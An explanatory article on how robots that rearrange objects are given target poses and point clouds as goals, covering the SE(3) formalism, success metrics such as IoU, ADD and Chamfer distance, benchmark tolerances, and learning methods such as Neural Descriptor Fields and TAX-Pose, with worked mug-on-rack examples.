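# Target poses and target point clouds as goals for robots that rearrange objects

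## What is a geometric goal?

A geometric goal specifies where an object should be in space when a robot finishes its task. It is commonly given as a target pose, which is the position and orientation the object should end up with, or as a target point cloud, which is the set of 3D points the object's surface should end up occupying. Both are used in rearrangement, which means moving objects to bring a physical scene into a specified goal state. Examples include loading a dishwasher and pushing a plug into a socket.

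In about the simplest case, from Tedrake's MIT course notes *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), a robot has to move a small foam brick lying on a table to a desired position and orientation. A harder task is to move a ceramic mug from a table onto a rack so that it hangs by its handle. Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019) gave this task to a real robot arm in *kPAM*, and several later groups have taken it up. A person who asks for it probably wants the mug on the rack, unbroken, fairly soon, and without the neighbouring glasses being knocked over. Only the first of these wishes is about where the mug ends up. It is much less clear what happens to the others when the robot receives only an end position, and the main question about goals of this kind is how much of what a person wants they can convey.

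### Poses and point clouds

An object's pose is its position and orientation. Chen (2021), in *Position And Orientation*, gives the example of a car that is 2 metres due north, which is its position, and facing west, which is its orientation. In three dimensions, position and orientation take three numbers each, so six numbers describe the pose of a rigid object.

The mug's position is measured in metres from a point on the table top in front of the robot, with x pointing away from the robot, y to its left and z up. The mug also has its own axes, which start at the centre of its base, with one pointing up through the mouth and another out through the handle. A mug standing 40 cm ahead of the table point and 10 cm to the right, with its handle pointing away from the robot, has the pose (0.40, −0.10, 0; 0°, 0°, 0°), where the last three numbers are turns about x, y and z. A target pose on the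 rack could be (0.60, 0.20, 0.30; 0°, −90°, 0°). The −90° turn tips the mug towards the robot, so that the mouth faces the robot and the handle points upwards, which is roughly how a mug hangs from a straight horizontal peg.

These six numbers determine where every part of the mug goes. A point p in the mug's own axes ends up at p′ = Rp + t, where R is the rotation and t is the shift. For example, the centre of the hole in the handle is 6 cm out from the mug's axis and 5 cm above its base, so p = (0.06, 0, 0.05). The quarter turn sends any (x, y, z) to (−z, y, x), which gives (−0.05, 0, 0.06), and adding the shift gives (0.55, 0.20, 0.36). If the rack has a peg running along y through that point, the mug is on the peg.

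The set of all such pairs of R and t is called SE(3). Each pair describes a rigid motion in 3D space, which is a rotation followed by a shift. SE(3) excludes stretching and mirror images, since moving a rigid object such as a mug can't produce either. This literature uses members of SE(3) to describe both an object's possible poses and its moves, because the move from the mug's current pose to its target pose is also a rotation followed by a shift.

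A target pose is specific to one particular object. Manuelli and colleagues show a reference mug hanging correctly on a rack, then a scaled-down mug in the same pose whose handle misses the rack entirely. Similarly, if the mug in the example above is scaled to half its size, the centre of its hole lands at (0.575, 0.20, 0.33), nearly 4 cm from the peg, even though the pose matches the target perfectly.

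A point cloud describes the object by points on its surface. A depth camera records the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and software can use the camera's calibration data to turn each pixel into a point in space. Baik, Kim and colleagues do this in *Text-Guided 6D Object Pose Rearrangement via Closed-Loop VLM Agents* (2026), then use image segmentation to assign the points to objects. For the mug, the result is a long list of x, y, z coordinates covering only the surfaces the camera could see.

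Such a list becomes a goal when each point is given a target location. He, Cai and colleagues (2026) define the goal this way in *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement*, as the location that every point of the object must move to. The input and output are both tables of N points, and each row must refer to the same point on the object in both tables (the correspondence), so a point on the rim stays a point on the rim. For a rigid mug, this carries the same information as a pose. He and colleagues recover the pose from the predicted cloud by fitting the rigid motion that best maps the first table onto the second. Manuelli and colleagues note that target locations for three points are enough, provided the points do not lie on one line. Target locations can also describe a goal for an object that bends, such as a shirt, which has no single rotation and shift.

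### Rearrangement as a formal task

The usual formal statement comes from *Rearrangement* by Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), who wanted a standard task for embodied AI, the study of systems that act through a physical or simulated body. They argued that shared tasks such as image classification had driven progress in computer vision, but that research on robots that handle objects lacked a clear task definition that worked across simulators.

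Their world consists of rigid parts, some of them connected by joints. A state of the world is the list of all the parts' poses, so the state space is a product:

S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, with each Sᵢ = SE(3).

Eighteen numbers describe the state of a scene with a table, a rack and a mug, six for each of the three parts. Some combinations of these numbers are impossible, for instance because a joint prevents them, but the definition still applies.

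An episode begins in a state s₀ and should end in a state s* from the goal set S*, the set of acceptable end states. Batra and colleagues stress that s* need not be unique. They suggest describing S* by predicates, yes-or-no tests that every acceptable state passes. For example, a great many states pass the test "The mug hangs on a peg by its handle". The simulated data behind *Goal State Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) include ten mug models, ten hooks, and five valid poses for each mug on each hook. A phrase directing the robot to the longer or the curved rack narrows the choice to one hook but still leaves five recorded poses. The goal set can also be continuous. When Manuelli and colleagues had their robot stand mugs upright on a shelf, they constrained the centre of the base and the direction of the mug's axis but not the rotation about the vertical, so the handle could point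 in any direction.

The robot does not receive S*. It receives a goal specification g, which a function φ produces from the starting state and the goal set:

g = φ(s₀, S*).

The robot must get from s₀ to some member of S* using only g and its own sensor readings. But the designer of the experiment normally has S* and uses it for scoring.

Most problems with a geometric goal come from φ, because g need not contain everything in S*. A target pose specifies only one member of S*. If a person would accept a mug on any of four pegs but the robot is given the pose for the second peg, the goal is stricter than the person intended. If another mug already occupies that peg, the robot can't tell from the pose's six numbers that the next peg would also be acceptable.

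Batra and colleagues list five kinds of goal specification:

- A geometric goal gives the transformation that each object should undergo, in coordinates.
- An image goal is a picture of the scene in its goal state, or several pictures. Objects that the picture does not show could be anywhere out of view.
- A language goal is a description, such as "move the chair to the right of the sofa", and usually fits many end states.
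- An experience goal lets the robot explore the scene in its goal state first. Someone then disturbs the scene, and the robot has to put it back.
- A predicate goal is a list of formal conditions, such as on(plate1, table1). It is precise, though not a natural way for people to talk.

Geometric goals vary in detail. The least detailed gives only the target position of the object's centre of mass. A bounding box around the object in its goal state gives more information, and a full pose gives the most for a rigid object. With several objects, the goal g is a tuple with one entry for each object that has to move, and it can leave the rest of the scene unspecified.

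Three of the five testbeds that Batra and colleagues released with their definition use geometric goals, each with a different level of detail. A table-organization contest specifies a target pose for each object. A grocery-storing task assigns all the objects to the same volume of shelf space. A house-cleaning task gives the desired position of each object's centre of mass but no orientation. Some later work uses even less detailed goals. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), one kind of goal is a pixel on a photograph of the table. The pixel represents a point on the table top, and the object has to come within a set distance of that point. This goal has two numbers, while a full pose has six, so it would be enough for sliding the mug aside but not for hanging it up.

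### What the state space leaves out

The eighteen numbers do not include velocities, masses, friction coefficients or time. Batra and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the state space only specifies the problem, as a start state and a set of acceptable end states. They take no position on the intermediate states a solution passes through. A simulator still has to model mass and friction when the robot pushes something.

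Judging robots only by the final arrangement is a sensible way to compare them, because it lets a classical planner and a neural network compete on the same task. But it ignores how the robot reached that arrangement, which matters to a person who wants a mug hung up. S* is a set of arrangements, so two episodes that end in the same arrangement count as equally good. If one robot lowers the mug onto the peg and another rams it on and chips the glaze, both have reached s*. The state can't record the chip, since a chipped mug has the same pose as a whole one. Batra and colleagues add a separate "do no harm" test to their scoring, acknowledging that the target alone is not enough. They also exclude cutting, melting, liquids and cloth from the first version of the task, so it can include an empty mug but not a mug of coffee.

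Leaving out the intermediate states also causes practical trouble. Manuelli and colleagues could compute a correct target pose for the mug, but that pose didn't specify a route, and the robot might hit the rack on the way. They therefore specified an approach pose by hand, shifted 10 cm back from the rack along the direction of the peg, and had the robot push the mug straight from there to the target. The follow-up *kPAM-SC* (2019) replaced such hand-specified steps with automatic planning, on the grounds that specifying them was labour-intensive and would hardly scale to more complex tasks.

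Mass and friction can determine whether a robot reaches a goal, even when the goal doesn't specify them. *Test-Time Spatial Reasoning for Robot Manipulation Using Generative Real-to-Sim* (Kapelyukh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a score, such as the height of a tower, and searches thousands of simulated arrangements for a good one. It outputs an ordered list of target poses. The paper distinguishes the pose G at which the robot lets go of an object from the pose G̃ in which the object settles, and the score depends on G̃. How the object settles depends on physics, including mass and friction, which the paper assumes are known.

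### Where the targets come from

Several fields use geometric goals. Research on task and motion planning, which works out sequences of actions together with collision-free paths, has long studied how to turn one configuration of objects into another, typically assuming that the shapes and poses are already known. In manufacturing, insertion tasks require geometric goals. Embodied AI adopted them as part of the rearrangement task. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reviews thirteen research challenges from 2020 to 2022, and rearrangement is one of its three themes.

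In each case, someone has to supply the numbers. An engineer who has 3D models of the object and its surroundings, such as a factory's CAD files, can place the object on screen and read off the pose. The table-organization contest mentioned above used such models. Its organizers provided 1,100 randomly generated pairs of starting and target scenes for practice.

Demonstrations are the other established source of geometric goals. He et al. train a network on examples that each contain the object's points at the start, the scene's points, and the object's points in the goal configuration. The trained network then proposes the goal points from the other two sets. They tried this on mug racks and on industrial insertions that need millimetre precision. A photograph of the finished scene can also provide the goal if software matches the objects in it to those on the table. *VARP* (2026) instead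 starts from a known goal state and renders visual cues from it, which its planner takes as input together with cues from the current scene.

The newest source of geometric goals is plain language. Baik and colleagues give a vision-language model (a model that takes in both pictures and text) an instruction and rendered views of the scene. If the model judges that the scene does not yet fit the instruction, it proposes a shift and a turn about one axis, the software applies them to a virtual copy of the object, and the loop repeats. On the part of the Open6DOR V2 benchmark that requires a full pose, the method with GPT-5.2 got the position right in 91.0% of tasks, the rotation in 51.1% and both in 46.4%. The best earlier method got both right in 26.3%. Rotation is clearly harder to get from a sentence than position, and the mug needs both, because it falls off the rack if it is in the right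 place but its handle points down.

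## How is it decided that a target has been reached?

No robot puts a mug at exactly the target coordinates, so a figure such as "46.4% of poses right" depends on a rule for what counts as right. The rule normally combines a distance, which measures how far the object ended up from its target, with a tolerance, the largest distance that still counts as success. There are several ways to measure the distance, and they give very different results for ordinary mistakes, such as a mug with its handle pointing the wrong way.

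### Comparing two poses

The simplest measure is the distance between centres. If c is the object's centre when the robot finishes and c* is its centre in the target pose, the distance is

d = ‖c − c*‖,

the length of the straight line between them. It ignores orientation. A mug 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide has its centre about 5 cm above the table when it stands and about 4 cm above it when it lies on its side, so a mug that has fallen over may be only 1 cm from its target.

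Orientation needs a measure of its own. A single turn about some axis always leads from one orientation R to another orientation R*, and the size of that turn is

θ = arccos((tr(RᵀR*) − 1) / 2),

where Rᵀ is the rotation that undoes R, and tr is the sum of the three diagonal entries of the matrix. The result lies between 0° and 180°. Between the mug standing on the table and the mug hanging from the peg, the trace is 1 and θ is 90°. This measure ignores position and also the size of the object. Turning a mug 10° about its own axis moves the hole in its handle by about 1 cm, whereas turning a metre-long broom 10° about one end moves the other end by 17 cm.

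Batra and colleagues propose both measures and suggest that a benchmark could combine them. But a sum of the two needs an exchange rate between centimetres and degrees, which somebody has to choose. They also propose the 3D intersection over union (IoU), which covers position and orientation in one number. If A is the region the object occupies at the end and B is the region it should occupy,

IoU = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B),

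which is the volume the two regions share, divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they do not overlap.

A 10 cm cube that is 2 cm off along one axis shares 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 cm³ with its target region, and together they cover 2,000 − 800 = 1,200 cm³, so the IoU is 0.67. If the cube is 2 cm off along two axes, the IoU drops to 640/1,360 = 0.47. The IoU drops much faster when a thin object is off across its thickness. A book 2 cm thick that is 1 cm off in that direction has an IoU of 0.33, although the same error along its 20 cm height would give 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, an object may be off by a third of its width in the direction of the error, which is 3.3 cm for the cube but only 0.7 cm across the book's thickness.

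IoU is unaffected by any rotation that leaves the occupied region unchanged, so a plain box that fills its target region upside down still scores 1. IoU is 0 whenever an object lies completely outside its target region, whether the gap is a centimetre or the width of the room.

### Comparing sets of points

The average distance between corresponding points, known as ADD, is common in research on estimating poses from images. Take m points p on the object's surface, and let (R, t) be the final pose and (R*, t*) the target pose. Then

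ADD = (1/m) Σₚ ‖(Rp + t) − (R*p + t*)‖.

ADD measures shifts and turns in the same unit, counting a turn by how far it moves the object's surface. But it compares each point on the object with the same point in the target pose, which causes problems with symmetrical objects. Suppose the robot puts a plain, unlabelled can of radius 3.3 cm in the right place, but rotated half a turn about its axis from the target pose. Each point on its side is now 6.6 cm from where it should be, so ADD over those points is 6.6 cm, even though the can looks the same as it would in the target pose.

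A variant called ADD-S allows for symmetry by comparing each point with whichever target point is nearest:

ADD-S = (1/m) Σₚ min_q ‖(Rp + t) − (R*q + t*)‖,

where q runs over the same surface points as p. For the can this is 0, as it should be. For a mug it is too lenient. If a mug stands half a turn away from its target, the points on its round body all have near neighbours in the target, and only the handle is out of place. Assuming that a tenth of the points are on the handle and are 2.5 cm from the nearest target point on average, ADD-S comes to 0.25 cm. ADD for the same mug is about 8 cm.

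A safer method is to list the rotations that leave an object unchanged, compute ADD for each, and take the smallest value. For the can, the list contains every rotation about its axis, but a mug with a handle has no such rotations. Whoever writes the list has to know what the person cares about. If the can's label should face the front, a half turn counts as an error again.

Camera data usually come without a correspondence. The Chamfer distance compares two clouds A and B by nearest neighbours in both directions:

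CD(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ min_b ‖a − b‖ + (1/|B|) Σ_b minₐ ‖a − b‖.

Some versions square the distances. The second sum increases when target points have nothing near them, such as those where the mug's handle should be. But several points can share one neighbour, so the Chamfer distance does not compare how many points the two clouds have in each place. If A has nine points in one spot and one in another 10 cm away, and B has one in the first spot and nine in the second, the Chamfer distance is 0.

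The earth mover's distance (EMD) prevents this by using every point exactly once. For two clouds of N points,

EMD(A, B) = min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖,

where π runs over all the one-to-one pairings of A with B. In the last example eight of the ten points have to travel 10 cm, so the EMD is 8 cm. It takes much more computation than the Chamfer distance, and it still ignores which physical point is which, so the can after half a turn scores 0 if its points are evenly spaced.

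EMD can also compare whole arrangements, with one entry per object. *STABLE* (2026), which describes a system for generating tabletop layouts, includes a rearrangement test on 500 scenes whose objects have been randomly shifted and turned. The score is the EMD between the repaired layout and the original, calculated over the objects' positions and rotations. Swapping two identical mugs does not change the score, whereas a benchmark with a separate target pose for each mug would count both as misplaced.

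### What two benchmarks accept

When a scene has several objects, Batra and colleagues advise against averaging their distances from their targets. If nine objects out of ten are exactly in place and the tenth is 3 m away, the average error is 30 cm, which doesn't describe any of them well. They prefer to test each object against its own tolerance and report the percentage that pass, which is 90% here. The tolerances can then differ, since a book may be fine anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase.

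In *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021), a wheeled robot with one arm works in simulated apartments, where it tidies up, moves groceries in and out of the fridge, and sets a table. In all three tasks, an episode succeeds if every target object ends up within 15 cm of its desired position, whatever its orientation, so a mug lying on its side can pass. This criterion is consistent with the goal the robot receives, which consists only of the start and target positions of each object's centre of mass. It also suits the benchmark's purpose of testing large movements of the base and arm. Grasping is simplified too, since an object within 15 cm of the gripper snaps into it on command.

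Still, 15 cm is a lot compared with the size of the objects. In the table-setting task, the robot should put a piece of fruit into a bowl. If the bowl is 16 cm across and the fruit is an apple 7.5 cm across, the apple can lie on the table against the outside of the bowl and still pass, because it is only about 12 or 13 cm from its target. Errors can also add up. If the bowl is 15 cm to the left of its target and the apple is 15 cm to the right of its own, both pass even though they are about 30 cm apart. Batra and colleagues' framework does allow tests of one object's pose relative to another's, such as the cup's relative to the saucer's, which would rule this out.

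Position-only tests are still in use. *EnvDreamer* (2026) reports results on a task in which a simulated arm moves an object and succeeds if the object ends within a set radius of its target.

Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Room Rearrangement*, devised a more detailed set of rules for AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The task uses an experience goal, with up to five objects changed in each room, so the agent sees the tidy room but never receives target coordinates. The scoring is still geometric:

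- An object that the agent can pick up passes if its 3D bounding box and the target bounding box have an IoU of at least 0.5.
- An object that only opens and closes, such as a fridge, passes if its openness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.2 of the target.
- A broken object fails wherever it is.

Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that an object can pass with a completely different orientation. For example, if a mug's handle sticks out 4 cm from a body 8 cm wide, the mug's bounding box is 12 cm long. Rotating the mug 180° about the body's axis leaves 8 cm of overlap out of a combined 16 cm, so the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the mug passes with its handle on the wrong side. Weihs and colleagues left the rule loose because the task was already hard enough.

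The benchmark reports several scores for each episode. *Success* is 1 if every object in the room passes and 0 otherwise. *Fixed strict* is the share of initially misplaced objects that the agent puts right, but it falls to 0 if the agent displaces any object that started in place. For example, an agent that restores three of four misplaced objects gets 0.75, or 0 if it also displaces a vase that started in place.

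Partial credit depends on each object's "energy", which is 0 if the object passes and 1 if it is broken. If a portable object's box overlaps the target box, but too little to pass, the energy is 0.5 × (0.5 − IoU), so at most 0.25. If the boxes do not overlap, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × min(d/2, 1), where d is the gap between them in metres. A fork whose box is 1 m from the target box therefore has an energy of 0.75, and one 20 cm away has 0.55. The score is the total energy at the end of the episode divided by the total at the start, so an agent that makes the room worse scores above 1. Doors and drawers get no partial credit.

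Weihs and colleagues' best learned agent succeeded in 0.3% of test episodes when it had to explore the tidy room first and restore it from memory. A scripted expert with access to all the true poses succeeded in 83.4%, so tight tolerances can't have been the main obstacle. The agents hardly had to place anything precisely, because the command to put an object down moved it straight into its goal state if the target location was visible and within 1.5 m. The main difficulty was noticing what had changed and remembering where it belonged.

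Success rates on this version of the task have since risen to about 18%. *Trial-Oriented Visual Rearrangement* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 18.5% success and 40.6% fixed strict on the test set. *Rethinking Visual Rearrangement from A Diffusion Perspective* (Qi, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported 17.8% and 38.8%. The two papers have the same four authors, but their figures are probably not comparable, because the success rate of an earlier method, CAVR, is 8.9% in the 2025 paper and 14.2% in the 2026 one. This suggests different versions of the data or different settings. Liu and colleagues used a version that fixed a bug in the open and close actions.

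Because the IoU threshold makes a range of positions acceptable, Qi and colleagues' model represents each object in its predictions by a spread of positions instead of an exact point. The benefit seems small, since replacing the spread with the coordinates of the centre lowered success from 17.8% to 16.7%.

### Does physics make simple tests sufficient?

Batra and colleagues argue that simple position tests like Habitat's are often enough, because physics rules out most of the wrong ways to pass them. In one of their examples, a lock only admits a key in one orientation, so if the key's centre is in the right place, its orientation must be right too. In another, a table holds little besides a saucer, a cup and a spoon. The only way to get the cup a few millimetres above the table top may be to put it on the saucer, and the only way to get the spoon higher still may be to put it in the cup.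 Similarly, a block can't stay at the height of a tower's fifth level unless there are blocks underneath it.

The position test is sufficient if and only if the goal set S* contains every state in which the objects can rest with each centre within the tolerance of its target. This condition is easier to meet because objects cannot rest in states where they would overlap or fall.

Whether a robot can reach the target without completing the task depends heavily on the tolerance. If a key's blade goes 2.5 cm into the lock, a key pushed in halfway is 1.25 cm from its target, so the tolerance has to be smaller than that. Detecting whether a cup has a saucer under it requires a tolerance of a few millimetres. Under Habitat's 15 cm rule, the cup passes with or without the saucer, and a tower of 5 cm blocks could pass while three levels short.

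In the target pose, the hanging mug's centre is 30 cm above the table and 6 cm below the peg. A mug lying on the table is about 25 cm too low, so it fails even with a 15 cm tolerance. If the peg is the only support at that height, the mug apparently has to hang from it, though not necessarily by its handle. The robot could slide the mug over the peg mouth first, so that its inner wall rests on the peg. Its centre would then be about 4 cm below the peg, 2 cm from the target height, which a 5 cm tolerance would probably allow but a 1 cm tolerance would not.

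A position test misses some mistakes at any tolerance. If a box's contents are evenly distributed, its centre is in the same place whether it stands upright or upside down, and it rests just as firmly, but the difference matters if there is a cake inside. IoU also misses this mistake, because the box fills the same region both ways up. The rotation angle catches it, at 180°, and so does ADD, because every point on the top is at least the height of the box away from its target. A position test also can't establish whether the door is locked, because turning the key in the lock barely moves the key's centre.

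So Batra and colleagues' claim holds for insertion and stacking if the tolerance is tight. It is much weaker for placing objects on flat surfaces, a large part of housework, because boxes, books and plates can rest stably the wrong way up.

### Checking a target on a real robot

A simulator stores the exact pose of every object, so a scoring program can read it directly. On a real table, software has to estimate the pose from sensor data, which introduces error. Batra and colleagues consider automatic scoring the most challenging part of moving the rearrangement task to physical robots, because the software would have to track arbitrary objects while they touch and hide one another.

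The effect of a measurement error depends on the test. An error of 1 cm hardly matters with a 15 cm tolerance. But if a 2 cm thick book is exactly in place and the software estimates its position 1 cm too far across its thickness, the measured IoU is 0.33 and the book fails the test. Measurement errors also affect position tests that depend on physics, because these need tight tolerances. In a simulator, a difference of a few millimetres is enough to distinguish a cup on a saucer from a cup on the table, but it is not enough when the measurement is off by 1 cm.

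When Qi and colleagues added random errors of about 1 cm to the depth images in a simulated experiment, the success rate fell only from 17.8% to 17.5%. But this noise affected what the robot perceived, while the simulator still used the true poses for scoring.

Hidden surfaces also make it harder to check whether a target has been reached. A single camera sees only about half of the can's side. Even when the can is perfectly placed, the rearmost points of a complete target cloud are up to 4.7 cm from the nearest visible point, so the Chamfer distance between the visible points and the target cloud is well above 0. Measuring only from the visible points to the target avoids this, but leaves the parts that the camera can't see unchecked. If a mug's handle is hidden behind its body, the image is compatible with a range of handle directions.

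A robot that has seen the finished scene can check whether it is getting closer to it. Liu and colleagues' simulated agent records a point cloud of the tidy room and later counts the points that differ from it. If an action reduces the count by more than a set threshold, the agent treats the action as successful; otherwise it tries another one. With retries, it succeeded in 18.5% of test episodes, compared with 11.3% when it tried only its first choice for each object. Most of the remaining failures came from changes that the agent did not detect, which can't be found by counting differing points.

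Batra and colleagues recommend that early experiments on real robots use simple tabletop scenes or environments with extra sensors, and standard object sets such as the YCB collection of household items.

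## How does a robot learn where one object belongs on another?

The mug's target pose, (0.60, 0.20, 0.30; 0°, −90°, 0°), is in room coordinates, measured from a fixed point on the table top. It is correct only if the rack hasn't moved since someone calculated the pose. If someone pushes the rack 15 cm further from the robot, the robot still takes the mug to the old coordinates and releases it 15 cm short of the peg.

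Hanging a mug is a relational placement task. Success depends on the pose of one object (the moved object, here the mug) relative to another (the anchor object, here the rack). Eisner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep SE(3)-Equivariant Geometric Reasoning for Precise Placement Tasks*, give a formal definition, which they take from *TAX-Pose* (Pan, Okorn and colleagues, 2022). Take one arrangement in which the task is complete, with the mug in pose X* and the rack in pose Y*. Another pair of poses X and Y also counts as complete if a single rigid motion T carries the whole arrangement over:

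X = T X* and Y = T Y*.

A person can pick up the rack with the mug on it and set both down elsewhere, and the task is still done. A target in room coordinates specifies one member of the goal set, whereas the relation includes one for every place the rack could stand. The relation includes slightly too many, because T can be any rigid motion, including one that turns the rack upside down, which would make the mug fall off.

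### Teaching the relation with ten demonstrations

A person can show a robot the relation by hanging a few mugs on the rack. Applying that relation to a mug of a different shape is harder. Manuelli and colleagues' system relied on a large dataset in which people had marked the relevant points by hand. *Neural Descriptor Fields* (Simeonov, Du and colleagues, 2021) replaced the marking with a network that learns from unlabelled shapes, plus about ten demonstrations per task.

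The network receives an object's point cloud P and any location x, which may be in empty space, and estimates whether x lies inside the object. It was trained on 100,000 simulated scenes with mugs, bowls and bottles. To estimate this correctly, the network has to encode in its inner layers where x is relative to the handle, the rim and other parts. Simeonov and colleagues discard the estimate and use the activations of these layers, a long list of numbers, as the descriptor f(x|P). The centre of the hole in the handle should then have similar descriptors on a tall mug and a short one.

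One location has no orientation, so the method (NDF for short) uses a rigid set of query points, scattered through the box that the rack occupies. During a demonstration, the program records the descriptors of all these points relative to the hanging mug. For a new mug with cloud P, it searches for the rigid motion T of the query points that minimises

‖F(T|P) − Ẑ‖,

where F(T|P) is the list of descriptors at the moved query points and Ẑ is the average list from the demonstrations. The search starts from a random pose and improves it step by step. Its result is the pose the rack would need for this mug to hang as the earlier ones did. Since the rack stays put, the robot applies the inverse motion to the mug.

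The descriptors satisfy

f(x|P) = f(Rx + t | RP + t)

for every rotation R and shift t, so they do not change when the location and the object move together. The descriptor field is therefore equivariant, which means that it moves along with the object. This property comes from the network's construction and not from training. Demonstrations with upright mugs should therefore also work for mugs lying on their side.

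Simeonov and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm and four depth cameras. After ten demonstrations with upright objects, the arm had to hang an unfamiliar mug by its handle or stand an unfamiliar bowl or bottle upright on a shelf. They compared NDF with Dense Object Nets, an earlier method that matches points between 2D images. The table shows the share of trials in which both the grasp and the placement succeeded.

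| Method and starting orientation | Mug | Bowl | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDF, upright | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| Dense Object Nets, upright | 45% | 11% | 24% |
| NDF, any orientation | 58% | 78% | 77% |
| Dense Object Nets, any orientation | 17% | 0% | 1% |

NDF's success with mugs fell by 30 points when their starting orientation changed, although equivariance should make that orientation irrelevant. Simeonov and colleagues attribute the drop to what the cameras see. Equivariance applies to rotations of the same point cloud, but when a mug is tipped, the cameras see its underside and lose sight of other parts, so they capture a different cloud.

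NDF placed bowls and bottles successfully in at least 97% of cases. This may be partly because the test only required stable contact with the shelf, so a bottle lying on its side could also pass.

With upright mugs, NDF's success rate rose from 46% after one demonstration to 70% after five and 88% after ten. Halving the spread of the query points reduced success to 63%, and doubling it reduced success to 42%, presumably because the points then picked up features that had little to do with the handle.

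### A rack that can move

NDF assumes that the anchor, such as a rack, has a known shape and stays in the same place from the demonstrations to the test, so it fails if somebody moves the rack. *SE(3)-Equivariant Relational Rearrangement with Neural Descriptor Fields* (Simeonov, Du and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by giving the anchor its own descriptor field.

In one of the demonstrations for this relational version (R-NDF), a person moves the gripper to the spot where the handle and the peg meet, and the robot records that point. The program scatters query points around it and records their descriptors twice, once relative to the rack and once relative to the mug. Given a new rack and mug, it first searches for the place on the rack where the descriptors match those recorded for the original rack, which should be the peg. It then searches for the motion of the mug that reproduces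 the recorded mug descriptors at that place, which should bring the handle to the peg.

A robot can't tell from a single demonstration which features matter. The mug's handle is on the peg, but its rim is also at a certain distance from the rack's post, and that distance could matter too. Demonstrations with mugs of different sizes are alike only near the contact, so averaging over several of them emphasizes the handle. In the mug test, R-NDF found a correct placement for 39% of upright mugs with one demonstration and 66% with several. Aligning the query points across the demonstrations before averaging raised the success rate to 78%. Adding a network that adjusts the mug's pose using the descriptors of both objects together raised it to 84%.

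The full method succeeded in 75% of trials with mugs in arbitrary orientations. It stacked a bowl on a mug in 74% of trials from upright poses and 70% from arbitrary ones, and stood a bottle in a container in 80% and 75%, respectively. Each figure comes from 100 simulated trials after ten demonstrations. A network that learned to output the relative pose directly from the same demonstrations succeeded in only 13% of trials with upright mugs. Another baseline, which aligned the new objects' whole shapes with those in the demonstrations, reached 56%, because it tended to line up the body of the mug but not the handle.

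These percentages measure whether the predicted pose was correct, not whether a robot could reach it. The simulator moved each object directly to its predicted pose, then checked that the objects were touching, correctly oriented relative to each other and not overlapping. Simeonov and colleagues also ran all three tasks on a real arm, but they show the results in pictures and video, without success rates.

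R-NDF still needs a descriptor field for each object category, including the anchor's, and one marked contact point. Small errors in marking this point hardly affected success, but larger ones reduced it sharply.

### The cross-pose

R-NDF locates the peg and the handle one after the other, so the errors can add up. TAX-Pose instead predicts the mug's motion from both point clouds together, without a marked contact point. Pan and colleagues call this motion the cross-pose.

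Its formula follows from the definition of relational placement. Start with a completed arrangement, the mug at X* and the rack at Y*. Now displace the mug by a rigid motion A and the rack by a rigid motion B, so that they are at AX* and BY*. The robot will move only the mug. With the rack at BY*, the motion T in the definition has to be B, so the mug has to end up at BX*. The cross-pose C must therefore satisfy

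C A X* = B X*, which gives C = B A⁻¹.

The robot undoes the mug's displacement and then gives the mug the same displacement as the rack.

In a flat example, seen from above and measured in units of 10 cm, the rack is at the origin and the mug belongs beside it at (2, 0). Somebody turns the rack 90° anticlockwise on the spot and slides the mug 10 units to the right, to (12, 0). The mug's movement, A, is the shift by (10, 0), and the rack's movement, B, is the quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Undoing A takes the mug back to (2, 0), and then applying B takes it to (0, 2). This is on the same side of the rack as before, whereas the original target in the room, (2, 0), is now on the wrong side. The order matters, because applying B first would take the mug to (0, 12), and undoing A would then take it to (−10, 12).

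A robot given a new mug and a new rack doesn't know A or B, because it has never seen that mug on that rack. During training, the program takes the two point clouds from a demonstration of the finished arrangement and moves the mug's by a random motion A and the rack's by a random motion B, so it already knows the correct answer, B A⁻¹. Ten demonstrations can therefore supply any number of training examples.

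The formula accounts for a rack that has moved, but not for the half-size mug whose handle missed the peg. X* and the cross-pose differ for every mug, so the network has to infer from the mug's shape which part goes on the peg.

### From matched points to a rigid motion

TAX-Pose predicts a destination for each point of the mug, then computes the rigid motion that best fits these destinations. A network could instead output the cross-pose directly as six numbers, but Eisner and colleagues report that this worked poorly in Pan and colleagues' experiments. A similar baseline also did poorly in the R-NDF tests, at 13%.

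A neural network first assigns each point in the two clouds a feature, a list of numbers that depends on the point's surroundings and on the other object. Comparing the features of mug point i with those of every rack point j produces weights wᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1 for each i. The weighted average of the rack points qⱼ,

vᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ,

is the soft correspondence of mug point i. It is soft because a mug point can match several rack points to different degrees.

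An average of rack points always lies on the rack or between its parts. Most of a hanging mug is in free space, so the network adds a residual vector δᵢ to each correspondence:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + δᵢ.

Suppose the rack in the flat example has just two points, at (0, 1) and (0, −1) after the turn, and a point on the mug's far side belongs at (0, 3). With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the soft correspondence is (0, 0.5). Adding a residual of (0, 2.5) moves it to (0, 3), which no weighted average of the two rack points could reach.

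The network also gives each mug point a weight αᵢ, so that points with more reliable destinations count for more. These weights add up to 1. The program then looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σᵢ αᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − ṽᵢ‖²,

where pᵢ is the current location of mug point i. This is a weighted version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Let p̄ and v̄ be the weighted averages of the pᵢ and the ṽᵢ. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix

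H = Σᵢ αᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(ṽᵢ − v̄)ᵀ

into H = U Λ Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Λ only stretches along the axes. Leaving out the stretch gives the solution:

R = V diag(1, 1, det(VUᵀ)) Uᵀ and t = v̄ − R p̄.

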